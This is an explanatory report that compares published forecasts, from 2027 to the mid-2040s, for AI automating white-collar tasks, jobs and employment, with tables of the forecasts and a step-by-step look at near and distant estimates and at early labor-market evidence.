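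Demand determines how many people a cheaper service needs, as in the analysts' example, but not what they are paid. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that pay depends on whether the remaining tasks require more expertise or less. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine entries and leaves the difficult cases, fewer people can do the job, so wages may rise while employment falls. If it takes over the difficult cases, more people qualify, so wages may fall while employment rises. A forecaster who expects automation to reduce both wages and employment could therefore be wrong about one of them even if they predict AI's abilities correctly.

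## Published dates for automating white-collar work

Published dates for automating white-collar work range from 2027 to the mid-2040s, but forecasters aren't all predicting the same thing. Some predict when AI will be able to do most office tasks, some when it could do whole jobs, and some how many people will lose their jobs. These changes could happen years apart.

### Tasks that AI can do

According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

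Microsoft gains if businesses believe this forecast, because it sells the AI assistant Copilot and has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. TechSpot reports that in the same interview Suleyman said he expected "professional-grade AGI" to win Microsoft a large share of the business market, so he was partly describing a future product.

Anson Ho's trial at Epoch AI, from the same month, led to much narrower forecasts. Besides asking AI systems to move an article between websites, Ho asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The page worked, but many of its results were far from the real model's. Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article from survey data, gave it about forty comments over two rounds, and still would have preferred to start from scratch.

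Ho gave each task a 5% or 10% chance of success by the end of 2026. The chance reached 50% in late 2027 for the web page, mid-2028 for moving the article and around the start of 2029 for writing one. Ho based the first two dates partly on METR's time horizons. For writing, Ho saw no trend to extend and relied on judgment. Ho expected slow progress there because coding is more lucrative for AI developers and easier to check.

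Epoch AI published Ho's guess that AI will do large chunks of Ho's job between 2027 and 2029, and that the job will last "a handful more years" after that. Even if AI wrote better podcast questions than the staff, for example, the staff would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

In February 2026, traders in a small market on the forecasting site Manifold, *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31*, had a median forecast of about 30% for the best score at the end of the year. They gave a 26% chance to a score below 20%.

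### Jobs that AI could do

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, as Farsight notes, AI becomes able to automate most white-collar jobs in October 2027. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the same group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They call such a system Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning it is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

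Anthropic's own prediction is for even sooner, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this prediction as including AI that can automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs.

The most distant of these dates comes from *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* by Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI. Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30% chance that this would happen within ten.

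### Jobs lost

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Critics accused him of hyping his company's product, and Axios pointed out that the interview followed a day on stage promoting it. Amodei replied that skeptics should ask what happens if he is right, and proposed a tax on AI use that would cost Anthropic money.

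Surveys have produced much milder forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from March 2026, reports that economists gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030 and 47% to moderate progress. The study also surveyed AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected only a small decline in labor force participation, in line with demographic change. The figure in the headline of HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* comes from the rapid scenario, which the economists considered less likely than moderate progress.

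Employers expect a net gain in jobs. FM magazine's *The future of jobs* describes a survey of more than 1,000 employers in 55 economies, which projected that 92 million jobs would disappear by 2030 and 170 million new ones would appear. Those totals cover every cause of change, not only AI.

The best source for specific occupations is Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which combines the predictions of a few dozen forecasters per question. The table shows its forecasts, as of December 5, 2026, of U.S. employment relative to 2025.

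| Occupation | 2030, median | 2030, middle half of the forecast | 2035, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −6.7% | −21.9% to +5.3% | −10.4% |
| Designers | −4.9% | −15.0% to +5.1% | −7.9% |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −14.3% to +4.1% | −9.7% |
| Services sales representatives | −2.3% | −14.9% to +6.8% | −8.8% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −0.5% | −8.8% to +7.1% | −5.2% |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +0.3% to +17.9% | +11.8% |

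These forecasts also include the effects of causes other than AI. If AI test scores stagnate, the forecasters expect total U.S. employment in 2035 to be 0.7% above its 2025 level, compared with 2.2% below it in their main forecast. They therefore seem to attribute a loss of about three percentage points to further AI progress. They also expect software developers' median hourly wage to be almost 10% higher in 2035, even with fewer developers.

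The next table puts the main forecasts together.

| Event | Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Date or probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Suleyman | February 2026 | AI fully automates most tasks in office professions | February–August 2027 | Judgment |
| Tasks | Ho | February 2026 | AI does three Epoch tasks well enough to use | 50% dates from late 2027 to early 2029 | Time horizons and judgment |
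| Tasks | Manifold | February 2026 | Best Remote Labor Index score | Median of about 30% at the end of 2026 | Prediction market |
| Jobs AI could do | AI 2027 | April 2025 | AI can automate most white-collar jobs | October 2027 | Scenario |
| Jobs AI could do | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Extrapolation and simulation |
| Jobs AI could do | Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 30% by 2035, median about 2045 | Revenue and computing power |
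| Jobs lost | Amodei | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, 10–20% unemployment | "Could" happen between 2026 and 2030 | Judgment |
| Jobs lost | FM magazine's employers | 2025 | 92 million jobs displaced, 170 million created | By 2030 | Survey |
| Jobs lost | Metaculus | December 2026 | Change in number of U.S. software developers | Median of −6.7% by 2030 | Combined forecasts |

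### How much of the disagreement is real

Some of these forecasts are compatible even though they seem to conflict. Suleyman expects AI to automate most of a lawyer's tasks by August 2027, while Metaculus's forecasters expect almost as many lawyers in 2030 as in 2025. Both could be right if lawyers spend more time on the remaining tasks or if cheaper legal work attracts more clients.

The gap of about 17 years between Lifland and colleagues' forecast and Erdil's median also shrinks when both refer to the same event. Lifland and colleagues ask when AI that *could* do all white-collar work will exist. Erdil's method estimates when AI will earn about as much as the world's remote workers do, which also requires enough data centers and customers. If the second event came seven years after the first, Lifland and colleagues' 35% to 65% chance before 2028 would apply to 2035, for which Erdil gave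 30%. The low end of that range is close to Erdil's figure, although people who expect very fast progress would probably consider seven years too long.

Amodei and the Metaculus forecasters both predict actual employment, so their numbers should be comparable. If the labor force stayed the same size, a rise in unemployment from 4.2%, the rate in June 2026, to 10% would reduce employment by about 6%. The forecasters give a 25% chance that total employment in 2030 will be at least 6.2% below its 2025 level, so they consider the low end of Amodei's range unlikely but plausible. Unemployment of 20% would reduce employment by more than 16%, well outside the middle half of their forecast.

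Forecasters still disagree about how soon AI will have the necessary abilities. The economists gave a 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030, far below the chance Lifland and colleagues give for the end of 2027, though the economists' scenario also includes physical work. The economists answered before METR's report on Anthropic, which was the largest reason for the November revision.

### A near forecast, step by step

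The November revision has three steps:

1. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues convert this to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times, which is roughly 2 to the power 0.8.
2. They estimate when this leads to a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that could replace a company's human researchers. All of them consider 2027 likely.
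3. That AI researcher speeds up progress until AI can do all other white-collar work too.

The first step is uncertain even on METR's own figures. *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a 95% interval of 1.5–2.8 for the measured speed-up of 1.9. Other assumptions about test difficulty widen the range to 1.1–2.9.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, adds that Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments. In one model, doubling that computing power speeds up progress by 1.24 times with no extra help from AI, which would leave a factor of about 1.6 of the twofold speed-up to explain. Tadepalli doubts the staff's reports of being 12 times as fast, because even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI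 asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared current models with GPT-5.2, so the answer excludes whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

The forecast for white-collar work depends mostly on the third step. If the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 70%, then a 35% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 requires the second milestone to follow the first by the end of the year in half of those cases. A 65% chance requires this in 93% of them. If the AI researcher arrived in July, AI would have less than six months to master law, accounting, sales and the rest of white-collar work.

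Tadepalli's main objection is to this step. METR studied the automation of AI research, and its report contains no evidence that an AI that excels at AI research would quickly lead to one that excels at law. Developers might first have to collect data in each field, which can't always be done quickly. The objection fits AI's poor results on work that needs judgment, but it doesn't show how long the delay would be. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the revision went in the right direction but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

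The group's dates have also moved a lot in one year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the group's timelines as only slightly shorter. The large revision in November came less than three months later. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but changes this large suggest that the November dates could move again.

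### A distant forecast, step by step

Erdil first estimates the wages paid worldwide for jobs that people can do from home. Workers receive about 60% of U.S. GDP, and these jobs account for 46% of U.S. wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

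To estimate when AI revenue will reach $20 trillion, Erdil uses the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia as a measure of the industry. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years. Erdil considers that far too pessimistic and assumes a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

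The date depends heavily on that percentage. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, so reaching $20 trillion takes 7.6 doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 22% | 20 |
| 30% | 34 |

Erdil says any reasonable slowdown gives a date decades away, so the exact percentage isn't essential. The main precedent is the revenue of internet companies, which doubled every year in the 1990s and grew ten times more slowly after the dot-com crash.

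Erdil checks the date by comparing the computing power of data centers with that of human brains. By the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-center chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, roughly 1/2,500 of Erdil's estimate for all the brains in the world. In 20 years, with spending of $10 trillion a year, data centers would have ten times the computing power of those brains. This standard is higher than necessary, since AI would have to replace only the people who work remotely. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the planned expansion of data centers could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Those agents may be much less capable than human workers, but the finding suggests that there could be enough computing power well before 2045.

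The forecast therefore depends on growth slowing before AI can speed it up. Erdil gave only a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster without a large increase in computing power. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is consistent with that. Revenue is a bigger problem for the forecast. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the people behind AI 2027 says that leading AI companies' revenue now exceeds even that scenario's prediction. That revenue shows no sign of the slowdown, although Erdil used a different series, from Nvidia.

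### What employment data show so far

The five years in Amodei's forecast end in May 2030, so it can't have failed yet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no material effect of AI on U.S. unemployment. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate. In July 2026, McCrory expected no noticeable AI-driven rise over the next year. Like Amodei, he works for a company that sells AI, and such a company can benefit as much from reassuring people about jobs as from claiming that its models are powerful.

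Young workers are the main exception. In August 2026, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though the title of their study begins "No Widespread Displacement". In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada's study, which Head Topics reported in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

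A 19% gap doesn't mean that AI eliminated 19% of the jobs, because the same gap would appear if employment in exposed jobs stayed flat while other employment grew by 23%. Exposed jobs may also differ from other jobs in ways unrelated to AI, such as how much companies overhired during the pandemic or how sensitive the jobs are to interest rates. In the Canadian case, a researcher who looked only at exposed jobs might have blamed AI for a general decline.

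The studies also can't show whether AI did the missing work. A company may hire fewer juniors because its senior staff work faster with AI, because managers expect better AI soon, or because business is bad. Unemployment rates can miss graduates who stop looking for work or take jobs below their qualifications. All of this evidence concerns AI that companies had already adopted, so it is of little help in predicting what stronger models will do by 2030. The results still help in judging Amodei's forecast, because losing half of all entry-level jobs should eventually produce a much larger gap than 19%, and in more than one country.

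### Forecasts that have come due

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta and other companies would probably have AI that year that could serve as "a sort of mid-level engineer". At the end of 2025, the best model in METR's January revision had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Mid-level engineers are expected to finish much longer projects, so the prediction was at least somewhat early.

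Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, and later raised this to 75%. At 75% of the predicted pace, the scenario's 30 months from publication to the automation of most white-collar jobs would become 40, moving the date from October 2027 to August 2028. But the grade combined very different results. In the same assessment, the AI 2027 group estimated that AI's boost to productivity was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In November, the group concluded from METR's report that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

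Traders on the Remote Labor Index market were probably too optimistic. The best official score is still Fable 5's 15.8% from July, before the newest models came out. Unless a higher official score appears by December 31, the result will be about half the traders' median forecast.

Ho's first deadline is also the end of December. Ho based part of the forecast on time horizons, which were expected to reach about a day by then, and GPT-6 Astra reached about a work week in September. But the leading models still failed every task in Hong and colleagues' October test, which included research reports and interactive data tools. The tasks weren't identical to Ho's, but the result suggests Ho was right to give such work a low chance of success in 2026.

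The period Suleyman predicted begins in February 2027, and whether he was right will depend on what counts as automating a task. He could claim that his prediction came true early by the standards of GDPval or MIT FutureTech's survey. But "fully automated" should mean that nobody has to fix the work, and the best agent still fails more than four in five projects on the Remote Labor Index.
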